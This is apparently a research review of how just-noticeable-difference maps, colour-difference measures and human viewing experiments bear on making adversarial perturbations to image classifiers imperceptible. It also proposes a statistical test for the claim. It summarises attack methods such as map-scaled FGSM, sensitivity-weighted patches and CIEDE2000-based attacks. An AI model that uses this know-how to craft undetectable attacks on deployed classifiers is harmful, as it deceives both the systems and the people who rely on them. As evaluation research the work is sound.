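$$L = \begin{cases} 17\left(1 - \sqrt{B/127}\right) + 3 & \text{if } B < 127 \\[4pt] \dfrac{3\,(B - 127)}{128} + 3 & \text{if } B \ge 127 \end{cases}$$

This gives a threshold of 20 grey levels at black, 3 at mid-grey and 6 at white. Wu and colleagues print the dark branch without the final 3, but the threshold would then fall almost to zero just below mid-grey and jump back to 3 at 127.

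The contrast term depends on $G$, which measures how steeply brightness changes at the pixel:

$$M_C = 0.115 \times \frac{16\, G^{2.4}}{G^2 + 26^2}$$

The permitted change, $T$, combines the two. Because their effects overlap, the formula subtracts part of the smaller one:

$$T = L + M_C - 0.3\,\min(L, M_C)$$

For a pixel in a flat, bright sky with $B$ = 191, $L$ is 4.5 and $M_C$ is 0, so the pixel can change by 4.5 grey levels. If the background is equally bright but textured, with $G$ = 60, $M_C$ is 8.0 and the pixel can change by 11.1 grey levels.

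A clean edge with the same gradient would also get 11.1, which is too generous, because people readily notice damage to edges. Wu and colleagues therefore count the different gradient directions in the 3 by 3 block around each pixel, treating directions in the same 12-degree band as one. With $N$ directions, the pattern term is

$$M_P = \log_2(1 + G) \times \frac{0.8\,N^{2.7}}{N^2 + 0.01}$$

The larger of $M_C$ and $M_P$ then replaces $M_C$ in the formula for $T$. In the table, the background is 191 throughout, and both the edge and the texture have a gradient of 60.

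| Pixel | Luminance term | Contrast term | Pattern term | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sky | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Slanted edge, 2 directions | 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 11.1 |
| Irregular texture, 5 directions | 4.5 | 8.0 | 14.6 | 17.8 |

The pattern term raises the allowance for the texture and leaves the edge's allowance unchanged. For the same total amount of noise, a map like this puts less of it on the edges.

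### Unequal sensitivity to colours

These formulas use only brightness, and green contributes far more to brightness than blue. *Active Image Indexing* (2022) alters pictures slightly so that a search engine can find edited copies of them. It multiplies a map of the Chou and Li type by 0.24 for red, 0.12 for green and 0.63 for blue, so the flat sky pixel can change by 1.1 grey levels in red, 0.6 in green and 2.8 in blue.

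Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, illustrate the difference with a small square of bright green. They add random noise of up to 15 grey levels to the green channel of one copy and the same noise to the blue channel of another. The noise is visible in the first copy and, they say, imperceptible in the second. The two perturbations are the same size under every L-p norm.

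Fixed weights make each colour threshold a scaled copy of the brightness threshold. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Full RGB Just Noticeable Difference (JND) Modelling*, instead trained a network to estimate a separate threshold for each of the three colour channels. It also allowed larger changes in red and blue than in green. But they supervised the training with image-quality formulas rather than human judgements, so those formulas limit how accurate the thresholds can be.

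### Scaling the perturbation by the map

The most direct way to use a map is to multiply the perturbation by it:

$$x'_i = x_i + \alpha\, T_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$, between −1 and 1, is the direction in which the attack pushes pixel $i$, $T_i$ is the map's value at that pixel, and $\alpha$ is the overall strength. When $\alpha$ is 1, no pixel changes by more than its estimated threshold.

*Active Image Indexing* compares this with the usual L-infinity limit on one photograph. With a uniform limit of 4 grey levels, the perturbation is visible in the sea and sky. The map-scaled version changes some pixels by as much as 23 levels and has a lower PSNR (34.4 dB against 36.4 dB), yet the paper describes it as much less perceptible. Since the total error is larger, the improvement must come from where the changes are made. However, the researchers judged the picture themselves. In other examples they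 set $\alpha$ to 3, which lets pixels change by up to three times the map's thresholds.

In *AdvJND*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020) applied a related map to adversarial attacks. They wanted to use human thresholds rather than the machine threshold that Akan and colleagues had just proposed. Their method starts from the perturbation produced by FGSM or its iterative version, I-FGSM. It squares the map's values, which exaggerates the difference between smooth and textured areas, and rescales the result so that the largest value equals $\epsilon$. It then divides any value below $\epsilon/2$ by four.

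Zhang and colleagues use an $\epsilon$ of 0.2, or 51 grey levels, for their main results. If the three pixels in the table above made up a whole image, the flat pixel would change by 0.8 levels, the edge by 5.0 and the texture by 51. The change to the texture pixel would be almost three times its threshold of 17.8. They discard the absolute thresholds because perturbations that small seldom fooled the classifier. The map then serves only to rank places from least to most tolerant of change.

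The next table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a more successful attack. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, and MiniImageNet contains a selection of ImageNet photographs.

| Attack | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | MiniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.33 | 83.4 | 97.82 |
| FGSM | 12.94 | 9.02 | 43.64 |
| FGSM with the map | 29.48 | 9.22 | 58.49 |
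| I-FGSM | 5.69 | 7.51 | 1.3 |
| I-FGSM with the map | 16.57 | 7.52 | 2.44 |

The map barely weakens the repeated attack on photographs. It weakens the attack much more on FashionMNIST, where plain backgrounds and simple shapes leave little texture to hide the changes. Zhang and colleagues also matched DeepFool's success rate on MiniImageNet in about half the time, taking 0.7 seconds per image compared with 1.41.

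Zhang and colleagues judged the pictures themselves, with the help of enlarged details, and had no outside viewers rate them. They also compared histograms of gradient directions, which stayed closer to the originals when they used the map. The comparison at equal $\epsilon$ favours their method because the map shrinks the perturbation nearly everywhere, so lowering $\epsilon$ alone would produce part of the improvement in quality. They also report that the repeated attack with the map at $\epsilon = 0.2$ looks about as good as the one without it at $\epsilon = 0.01$, while fooling the classifier more often. This is a better argument for the map, although it still relies on their own judgement that the two look alike.

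A watermarking experiment better separates the effect of where changes are placed from the effect of their size. *CASIAL* (2026) hides a message in a picture with or without JND scaling, at almost the same PSNR (40.82 and 40.79 dB). Scaling raised SSIM from 0.967 to 0.978 and cut LPIPS, on which lower means more similar, from 0.0202 to 0.0074. Average accuracy in recovering the message fell only from 99.82% to 99.40%. Without scaling, the network tended to put strong changes in smooth backgrounds. The similarity scores were computed rather than given by viewers, but they show that moving the same amount of error to different parts of an image can change a perceptual score considerably.

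### Charging more for visible changes

An attack can instead leave every pixel free to move and add a cost that is higher where people are more sensitive. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, do this for adversarial patches. Their patch covers 84 by 84 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, about 14% of it, and starts as an exact copy of what is already there. The sensitivity of a pixel is

$$\mathrm{Sens} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\min(\sigma_x, \sigma_y)} + \lambda}$$

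where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of neighbouring pixels along the row and down the column, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty multiplies each pixel's absolute change by its sensitivity and averages the results over the patch.

Using the smaller of the two deviations protects horizontal and vertical edges. In texture where both deviations are 64, the sensitivity is about 1/8. On a vertical edge where the deviation is 64 across the edge and 4 along it, the sensitivity is about 1/2, so the same change counts four times as much. Diagonal edges aren't protected in this way because they vary in both directions.

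Dutta and Zhang also use sensitivity to choose where the patch goes. They compute a heat map of the regions that matter most to the classifier, divide it by sensitivity and choose the window with the highest total. This favours places where the classifier is vulnerable but people are less likely to notice a change. When the attack updates a pixel, it scales red, green and blue by the same factor, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but keeps its basic colour.

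On ImageNet, 99.4% of these patches made the Swin-B classifier label the image "toaster". The main comparison method, MPGD, confines an ordinary L-infinity attack of up to 16 grey levels to the patch, and it succeeded on 70.5%. SSIM inside the patch was 0.97 for IAP and 0.80 for MPGD. IAP's patches for VGG16 were more conspicuous, with an SSIM of 0.90.

Dutta and Zhang also showed 28 participants 20 pairs of pictures each, half made with IAP and half with MPGD, and asked which picture in each pair was adversarial. Participants could also answer that both looked clean or that both looked adversarial. They identified the altered picture in 4.2% of the IAP pairs and 94.5% of the MPGD pairs. All had a background in machine learning and 82% knew about adversarial examples, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the low IAP figure.

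The result is good evidence that people seldom noticed the IAP patches under these conditions. It doesn't show that the patches were below a JND, because participants with only a faint suspicion could answer "both clean", whereas a forced-choice test would have made them pick an image. Participants may also have learned from the MPGD pairs to look for much coarser noise. Repeating the test without the "both clean" option and the MPGD pairs would deal with both problems.

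Sun, Jin and Lin (2022), in *Minimum Noticeable Difference based Adversarial Privacy Preserving Image Generation*, take a different route to a similar goal. They want people to be able to share photographs that look normal but defeat automatic recognition. By their own count, existing attacks on ImageNet produced images with PSNRs of about 30 to 35 dB and an SSIM of 0.78 to 0.89, and the damage was visible. Their method adds this quality cost to the attack's loss:

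$$\beta_1 \|z - x\|_1 - \beta_2\,\mathrm{SSIM}(z, x) + \beta_3 \|g(z) - g(x)\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the original, $z$ the adversarial image and $g$ its gradients, and the $\beta$ values are weights. The formula contains no JND map. The L1 term penalises a change of one grey level equally in sky and in grass. If $g$ consists of plain differences between neighbouring pixels, the last term is the absolute total variation of the perturbation, which doesn't favour textured areas either. Only the SSIM term favours changes in busy areas.

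For targeted attacks, Sun and colleagues set a demanding test by choosing the label that the classifier considered least likely. They also had people rate the pictures, and report better average ratings, PSNR and SSIM than for the attacks they compared. Unlike a threshold test, quality ratings don't measure whether viewers can detect a change, because a viewer can see that two photographs differ and still rate both as excellent. Sun and colleagues define the "minimum noticeable difference" as the smallest difference people can distinguish, but their procedure reduces a weighted loss and doesn't search for the point at which viewers begin to notice a change.

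### Measuring the change as a colour difference

Zhao, Liu and Larson replace the ruler itself. Instead of measuring the perturbation in red, green and blue values, they use CIEDE2000, a colour-difference formula from the International Commission on Illumination. It describes each colour by lightness, chroma (roughly, how vivid it is) and hue:

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}$$

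The weights $S_L$, $S_C$, $S_H$ and $R_T$ come from large studies of human colour judgements and vary with the colours involved. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally can't see a difference below 1, can see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance.

Their faster attack, PerC-AL, changes the picture until the classifier is wrong, then reduces the colour difference from the original until the classifier is right again, and repeats. It keeps the successful image with the smallest difference. It rounds to whole grey levels at every step, so its images still fool the classifier after they are saved.

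The table covers targeted attacks on Inception v3 using 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. C&W is the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, DDN is a faster attack that also minimises L2, and PerC-C&W is C&W with the colour difference in place of L2. The last column gives a typical difference per pixel, calculated by dividing the published total by 299, the square root of the number of pixels.

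| Attack | L2 | L-infinity, grey levels | Total colour difference | Typical difference per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 | 0.38 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 | 0.19 |

The colour-based attacks make larger changes by both norms but smaller ones by CIEDE2000. The typical difference is well below 1 for all four attacks, though, so the improvement may be invisible in most pictures. Zhao, Liu and Larson say that the choice of measure may matter little when perturbations are small. They found a clearer benefit when they required the classifier to be confidently wrong. At their strictest setting, with untargeted rather than targeted attacks, the typical difference was 0.81 for C&W and 0.39 for PerC-AL.

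Even 0.39 doesn't guarantee invisibility, because an average can hide a concentrated change. If 1% of the pixels differ by 5 and the rest not at all, the typical difference is only 0.5, yet people could easily see the change if those pixels are next to each other. Zhao, Liu and Larson show sample pictures but report no experiment with viewers. They also acknowledge that their method does poorly in smooth areas with dull colours, such as a grey wall, which lack the texture or vivid colour that would hide a change. In a further version, they combine the colour difference with a weight for local texture, which moves changes out of smooth areas.

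CIEDE2000 is awkward to optimise. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses plain Euclidean distance in CIELAB, an older colour space, because it takes less computation, though it is somewhat less accurate.

Both measures compare colours one pixel at a time, so they can't distinguish fine speckle from a broad patch of changed colour. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) compared PerC-AL with C&W on ImageNet. PerC-AL again produced the smaller colour difference (90.62 against 152.51), but it distorted the image's low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading, more than twice as much (1.59 against 0.67).

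### When every pixel is below its threshold

JND maps share this weakness. Brightening the right half of the flat sky at grey level 191 by 4 levels keeps every pixel within the 4.5 levels the map permits. But on the 220 cd/m² screen from the first section, the right half becomes about 5.4 cd/m² brighter, which is above the threshold of about 1.3 cd/m² given by the Weber's law constants used there. A viewer would see a vertical line down the middle of the sky. The map doesn't account for this line because it was computed from the original picture, which has no edge there.

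The usual test of maps doesn't expose the problem. Wu and colleagues add noise to each pixel in proportion to the map, with a random sign, and scale it so that every map adds the same total amount. This compares maps fairly for random noise, but an attack takes its signs from the classifier's gradient, and neighbouring signs can line up into stripes or blobs. *Active Image Indexing* reports a regular pattern in its own perturbations, which it traces to resizing the picture before the network processes it, though it also says the changes are very hard to notice. Dutta and Zhang acknowledge a related flaw in their patches, where single pixels can become unnaturally bright or dark beside their neighbours.

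Some compression and watermarking models deal with part of this by setting thresholds for patterns instead of pixels. They use the discrete cosine transform, the step in JPEG that rewrites each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns, each weighted by a coefficient. Raising a whole block by 4 grey levels changes only the coefficient for average brightness, by 32. Random noise of plus or minus 4 spreads over all 64 coefficients and typically changes each by 4. A threshold on coefficients can therefore rule out the uniform shift and allow the noise, although both change every pixel by 4.

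*Watermark Embedding and Detection* (2007) describes the best-known model of this kind, by Andrew Watson. Watson's model sets a separate threshold for each wave pattern in each block of the picture. The thresholds rise with the block's brightness, so a block twice as bright as the picture's average gets thresholds about 1.57 times as high. A pattern's threshold also rises when the original block already contains a lot of that pattern. But Jin, Yu and colleagues point out that models that set thresholds separately for pixels or frequency bands can't capture masking across the whole picture.

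The pixel formulas don't account for viewing conditions. The Chou and Li map takes only grey levels as input, so it gives the same thresholds for a dim phone at arm's length and a bright monitor close up. Designers also choose different allowances. *Tenacious tagging of images via Mellin monomials* (2012) sets its watermark at about 1 grey level in smooth areas such as blue sky and 10 in complex texture. Its allowance for sky is far stricter than the 4.5 calculated above.

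Thresholds learned from data are limited by the distortions in that data. Jin, Yu and colleagues note that most datasets of human JNDs come from work on image and video coding and cover only a few compression methods, whereas one standard collection of damaged images contains 17 types of distortion. None of the 17 is a perturbation optimised against a classifier, and a map fitted to JPEG damage may give the wrong thresholds for such a perturbation.

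No pixel-level map of human thresholds from 2025 or 2026 appears to solve these problems. *CASIAL* uses JND scaling to place a watermark, and the FeatJND maps of Zhao and colleagues, also from 2026, apply to networks rather than people. Existing visible-difference predictors are a more promising check. They compare two complete pictures and estimate the chance that an average observer could tell them apart. An attacker could use a JND map to place the perturbation and then run such a predictor on the finished image. The predictor should detect a line across the sky that the map had missed.

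## At what strength do people notice adversarial perturbations?

Most researchers who designed map-based attacks judged the images themselves. Others have shown volunteers adversarial images with increasingly strong perturbations and recorded their answers. Most of these researchers set the strength with an L-infinity limit, usually between 1/255 and 16/255 (1 to 16 grey levels).

### Spotting an altered photograph

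Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, propose training classifiers on adversarial images while leaving the most informative parts of each picture untouched. To find out whether people notice perturbations at the usual limits, they also asked 330 people recruited online whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Participants first saw two examples, one perturbed by 8 grey levels and one by 1, each next to a clean picture. They then judged 50 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which showed ten birds, each in a clean version and in versions perturbed by at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels.

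People almost always missed the weakest perturbations. They identified most of the altered pictures at 4 grey levels and more than 80% at 8. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that 8 grey levels, a common limit in research, may produce images that are too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks.

The classifiers failed at perturbations much weaker than those most people noticed. An ordinary ResNet50 labelled 73.7% of the clean bird pictures correctly, but only 0.15% of those with a perturbation of one grey level, so its label-change threshold is usually no more than one grey level.

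Four-fifths of the pictures were perturbed, and a participant who always answered "perturbed" would have detected all of them. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate (the share of clean pictures that people call perturbed), which Redgrave and Czajka plot beside it. Participants also saw each bird five times, so they may have compared versions from memory.

### With and without the original

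*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a reference picture helps people notice perturbations. Computer science students filled in 1,526 questionnaires, each with about 20 pictures or pairs. The questionnaires covered 20 attacks on six datasets. Some students compared each altered picture with its original, some saw three other clean pictures from the same dataset, and some had no reference. The last column below subtracts the false alarms from the detections.

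| Reference | Altered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 points |
| Three other clean pictures | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 points |
| None | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 points |

Students with no reference caught more altered pictures than those given three clean examples, so Liu and colleagues reject the idea that unfamiliar viewers are easier to fool. But the students without a reference also flagged nearly twice as many clean pictures. After subtracting false alarms, they did slightly worse, so they caught more because they were more willing to call any picture altered, not because they were better at telling altered pictures from clean ones.

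These averages include conspicuous patches and colour filters. For attacks that add faint noise to the whole picture, mostly with a limit of 8 grey levels, students flagged 62.0% of the altered pictures when shown the original alongside and 49.4% when shown other clean pictures. Seeing the original made a bigger difference for a colour filter. Students noticed the filter in 98.6% of pairs, but flagged only 33% to 39% of the filtered pictures when they couldn't see the original, probably because many ordinary photographs have filters.

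Noise was also harder to spot in ImageNet's detailed photographs than in pictures of digits on plain backgrounds, as expected from contrast masking.

Other studies also find that people detect stronger perturbations more often, but they disagree about the strength at which detection starts. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) adds noise to photographs of faces so that image generators can't learn to imitate them. Volunteers looked at 30 pairs of original and altered faces at each strength and tried to identify the altered face in each pair. They succeeded 35.0% of the time at a strength of 4 grey levels, 60.8% at 8 and 88.3% at 16.

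Viewers picked out the altered face 35% of the time at the 4-level perturbation, while guessing between two pictures would give 50%. The paper nevertheless calls this perturbation indistinguishable and says that viewers performed at chance. If viewers had to choose, they picked the clean face 65% of the time, which would suggest that they saw a difference but misjudged which picture was altered. If they could decline to answer, 50% is the wrong baseline. The Z-scores that the paper presents as complementary evidence (−0.39, 0.28 and 1.23) add little, because they are close to what converting the same percentages to a normal curve would give.

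*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) found much lower sensitivity. Eleven online workers judged each face on its own. For one attack, the majority answer was correct for 47% of faces at a perturbation limit of 10 and 68% at a limit of 25. These figures aren't directly comparable with the bird results because they include unaltered faces and workers could answer that they couldn't tell. The perturbations also grew proportionally less than the limits did, from an average magnitude of 4.5 to 6.6.

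Average ratings can hide how many people noticed a perturbation. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared altered pictures with their originals and rated the difference 1 if they couldn't see it, 2 if they could see it but it wasn't annoying, and 3 if it was annoying. The average was below 2 at perturbation limits from 1 to 8 grey levels and above 2.5 at 16 and 32. Most people could have seen the change even where the average was below 2. If 80% of viewers answer 2 and the rest answer 1, the average is 1.8.

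The attacker's goal also affects visibility. According to *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019), visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against robust networks.

### Undetected in a glance

The strictest of these detection experiments used very small perturbations. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) showed people two pictures for 100 milliseconds each, separated by a grey screen for 100 milliseconds, and asked whether the two were completely identical. Each altered picture appeared in four trials: clean then altered, altered then clean, clean twice and altered twice. Someone who guesses, or who always says "different", therefore scores 50%.

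Fifty people completed 138,096 trials across all strengths. They scored 51% when the perturbation had an L2 norm of 1, with pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, changes each value by about two-thirds of a grey level. Participants scored 97.4% on occasional catch trials, which showed two obviously different pictures, so they were paying attention.

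Guo, Lee and colleagues designed these perturbations to change the activity of neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The neurons responded even at an L2 of 1. This compares monkeys with people, but it suggests that a change can affect a visual system while being almost undetectable in a brief look.

### Influence on what people see

In an influence experiment, people say what a picture shows, not whether it has been altered. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used this approach with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. In each session, participants chose between two answers, such as cat or dog. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that cut short further processing of the picture.

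Elsayed and colleagues changed each pixel value by up to 32 grey levels, enough for people to notice. They point out that the definition of an adversarial image doesn't require the change to be imperceptible. They optimised the perturbations against ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze.

People made more mistakes when a perturbation pushed a picture towards the other answer. To check whether poorer image quality alone caused these mistakes, Elsayed and colleagues also flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation has the same size and nearly the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. In a later analysis of the same experiment, the unflipped perturbation raised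 people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points more than the flipped one (95% confidence interval).

The upside-down control does not rule out that the correctly oriented perturbation hides important details, such as a cat's ears. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this by removing the correct answer from the choices. They might show an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and offer only "cat" and "dog". Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives people no reason to prefer "dog", yet they chose the targeted label more than half the time in all three groups of pictures.

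These perturbations were very large, though. Guo, Lee and colleagues convert the limit of 32 grey levels to an L2 of 48.7, and note that an L2 above 20 is enough to paste a new object into a picture. People's mistakes at that strength are less surprising.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reduced the limits to 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels and removed the time pressure. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph, which stayed on the screen until they chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants, who each completed 104 trials. Eight of these were catch trials, and the researchers excluded people who failed them.

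One experiment compared two copies of an image, one pushed towards its correct label and the other away from it. People favoured the first, but they might have preferred it because it looked sharper. Another experiment compared a perturbation towards a wrong label with a mirror image of the same perturbation. Mirroring preserves a perturbation's size and statistics but not its visibility, since people found the unmirrored version more distorted. A further test suggested that this difference in distortion didn't drive their choices.

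In the most convincing experiment, participants saw two copies of a picture of an omelette, one perturbed towards the label "cat" and the other towards "truck". They sometimes had to choose the more cat-like copy and sometimes the more truck-like one. Their answers changed with the question, so a general preference for the sharper or less noisy copy can't explain the result.

With perturbations of 2 grey levels, people in this experiment chose the copy that the attack favoured on 52% of trials, while a neural network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. The human bias grew with perturbation strength, but people still made few mistakes when naming single pictures at 16 grey levels.

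### How a two-point bias can be reliable

If participants saw the four strengths equally often, each completed 24 trials at 2 grey levels. Guessing would give 12 choices in the predicted direction on average, and choosing that direction 52% of the time would give about 12.5. Chance typically moves one person's count by about 2.4, so nobody could identify the bias from a single participant's answers.

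Across 389 participants, though, there are 9,336 trials. If they are independent, the standard error of the percentage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{9336}} \approx 0.0052$$

or about half a percentage point. A bias of 2 points is almost four times as large, which would be very unlikely if everyone were guessing. A perturbation would produce this bias if it decided one trial in 25 and people guessed on the other 24.

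The result also bears on detection, although Veerabadran and colleagues never asked these participants whether they had noticed an alteration. If people got no information about the difference between two pictures, they would choose each one half the time, whatever the question. A reliable 52% therefore shows that a 2-level perturbation influenced their choices, though many of them may have felt that they were guessing.

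Researchers dispute how far this resembles machine vision. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often anticipate the labels that networks gave to adversarial images, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on features such as colour. The agreement fell almost to chance when they controlled the choice of images and answers. The 52% result avoids some of these problems because it comes from two questions about the same pair, but it still shows only a slight shared sensitivity.

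### When people stop recognising the picture

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) examines the opposite failure, in which a picture changes so much that people can't recognise it but a model still labels it correctly. The attack lowers the loss for that label while keeping the perturbation above a minimum L2 distance. Jin and colleagues study much the same problem with their tolerance threshold.

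Borji tested people only in a pilot with five participants and 260 usable judgements. Participants saw small CIFAR-10 pictures one at a time and chose one of the ten labels or "cannot tell". The control was random noise with the same L2 norm as the adversarial perturbation. The main evidence comes from other networks used as stand-ins for people, and the paper supplies materials for a larger human study that has not been run yet. The table converts each minimum L2 to a typical change per pixel value.

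| Minimum L2 | Typical change, grey levels | Correct, attack | Correct, random noise | "Cannot tell", attack | Judgements, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 85% | 7% | 40 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 88% | 73% | 6% | 16 |
| 2.5 | 11.5 | 88% | 81% | 0% | 17 |
| 5 | 23 | 63% | 50% | 11% | 19 |
| 8 | 37 | 37% | 44% | 37% | 19 |
| 12 | 55 | 9% | 8% | 78% | 23 |
| 16 | 74 | 8% | 5% | 83% | 12 |

The model's accuracy is 100% in every row, partly because Borji kept only pictures that the model still labelled correctly. The comparison also favours the model because people could decline to answer and the model couldn't. At the largest distance, ten of the 12 answers were "cannot tell". If those participants had guessed among the ten labels, accuracy would probably have been about 17% instead of 8%, still far below the model's.

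It is less clear whether the perturbation has an effect that ordinary noise doesn't. At the largest distance, a second network, VGG-11, recognised 48.5% of the attacked pictures, compared with 14.5% of those with random noise. Borji suggests that the attack destroys less recognisable structure because it has to preserve the model's label. Another possibility is that the attack adds evidence for the label that both networks can use and people can't. The human results in the two conditions are too similar, given the small sample, to separate these explanations.

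The table also shows that people recognised the attacked pictures as well at a typical change of 11.5 grey levels as they did with no change, although the other experiments suggest that many would have noticed noise of that size. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had earlier tested recognition in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). They asked 349 people to identify handwritten digits and found that performance dropped sharply once the attack had changed more than about 14% of the pixels. Such results can support a claim that people still see the original content, but not a claim that they see no change.

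### A test that would justify "imperceptible"

A pixel limit alone can't establish that a perturbation is imperceptible, because what people notice also depends on how they view the image. Showing the original alongside makes an alteration easier to find, and more viewing time should also help. But more time also makes people less likely to mistake a cat for a dog. A brief presentation is therefore a good way to test whether a perturbation can influence people's judgments, but it may miss alterations they would notice if they looked for longer.

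Display size affects how much fine detail a viewer can see in a picture. Elsayed and colleagues' pictures were about 14 degrees wide, while sharp vision covers roughly the central 5 degrees, so a brief look would miss fine detail near the edges. In the experiment by Guo, Lee and colleagues, 224 pixels covered about 8 degrees, or 28 pixels per degree. Doubling the picture's width would reduce this to 14 pixels per degree and usually make the grain of the noise easier to see.

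A suitable test would show the original at the top of the screen with two pictures below it, one identical to the original and one altered. The viewer would have to pick the altered one, with no time limit and no option to decline. The altered pictures should still fool the model after being saved as 8-bit files. The researchers would fix and report the screen, its brightness, the viewing distance and the size of the pictures on it.

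Careless answers from participants would make any attack look imperceptible. Including a few image pairs with an obvious alteration would identify participants who aren't trying. Liu and colleagues discarded a test on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform because workers gave nearly random answers, even when the pictures were identical or completely different.

A reasonable criterion for calling a perturbation imperceptible is that the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for people's accuracy lies below 55%. If people notice the change on a share $q$ of trials and guess on the rest, their accuracy is $0.5 + q/2$, so at 55% they notice it on one trial in ten. The usual JND criterion of 75% is too generous, since it lets people notice the change half the time. A criterion of exactly 50% wouldn't work, because no finite number of trials can prove that accuracy is exactly 50%.

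To estimate an accuracy near 50% to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, the number of trials is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{m^2}$$

Passing the test takes more trials, because the measured accuracy may be slightly above 50% by chance. The last column gives the number of trials needed for a truly undetectable perturbation to pass 80% of the time.

| Accuracy to rule out | Share of trials noticed | Trials for a margin of that size | Trials to pass 80% of the time |
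|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 97 | 155 |
| 55% | 10% | 385 | 619 |
| 52% | 4% | 2,401 | 3,865 |

These numbers assume independent trials, but answers from the same person may be correlated because some people notice perturbations more easily than others. If each person completes 20 trials and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05, the required number of trials rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The 55% criterion would then require about 1,210 trials, or 61 people.

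The test should also include many pictures and report the results for each one separately. An average of 52% correct could mean that everyone sees the alteration in 4% of the pictures and nobody sees it in the others. Estimating the percentage of correct answers for a single picture to within 10 percentage points takes 97 trials, preferably with 97 different people.

In many attacks, the people who see the altered picture will never see the original, so the picture only has to look unsuspicious on its own. To test this, researchers could mix altered and clean pictures in equal numbers, show each person only one version of each photograph and ask which ones look altered. If people flag both kinds equally often, within a margin set beforehand, the perturbation is unsuspicious under those conditions. A side-by-side comparison might still reveal it, as it did with the colour filter.

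## Which distance measures best predict what people notice?

A program that tries hundreds of versions of an image can't have people judge each one, so it uses a computed distance from the original. Ideally, people would start to notice a change at the same distance for every image and kind of change. A weaker requirement is that the distance rank altered images in the same order as people do. Researchers have tested L-p norms, SSIM and newer measures against both standards, and the results seem to conflict.

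### Three changes to a striped patch

Suppose an 8 by 8 pixel patch has vertical stripes, each two pixels wide, that alternate between grey levels 100 and 180. We can shift the stripes one pixel sideways, brighten every pixel by 10 grey levels, or add noise that brightens half the pixels in each column by 10 and darkens the other half by 10. In the table, L0 is the number of pixels that change.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | PSNR | SSIM |
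|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel shift | 32 | 453 | 80 | 13.1 dB | 0.018 |
| 10 levels brighter | 64 | 80 | 10 | 28.1 dB | 0.998 |
| Noise of ±10 levels | 64 | 80 | 10 | 28.1 dB | 0.970 |

If these stripes were part of a photographed shirt, few viewers would notice a one-pixel shift of the whole picture unless they switched rapidly between the two versions. Yet the shift has more than five times the L2 distance of the other two changes, and its SSIM is almost zero because the new stripes are uncorrelated with the old ones. Only L0 ranks the shift as the smallest change, and it does so just because half the pixels happen to keep their values.

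The brightening and the noise are the same size under every L-p norm. A norm doesn't take into account where each change is or whether it goes up or down, so it can't distinguish an even change from grain. SSIM gives the two different scores, and the gap is wider on a flat patch at grey level 100, where the brightening scores 0.995 and the noise 0.37. This is consistent with human vision, since people see noise more easily in smooth areas. But the brightening barely lowers the SSIM score on either patch, although a viewer with both versions side by side could easily see a step of 10 levels.

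### Neither necessary nor sufficient

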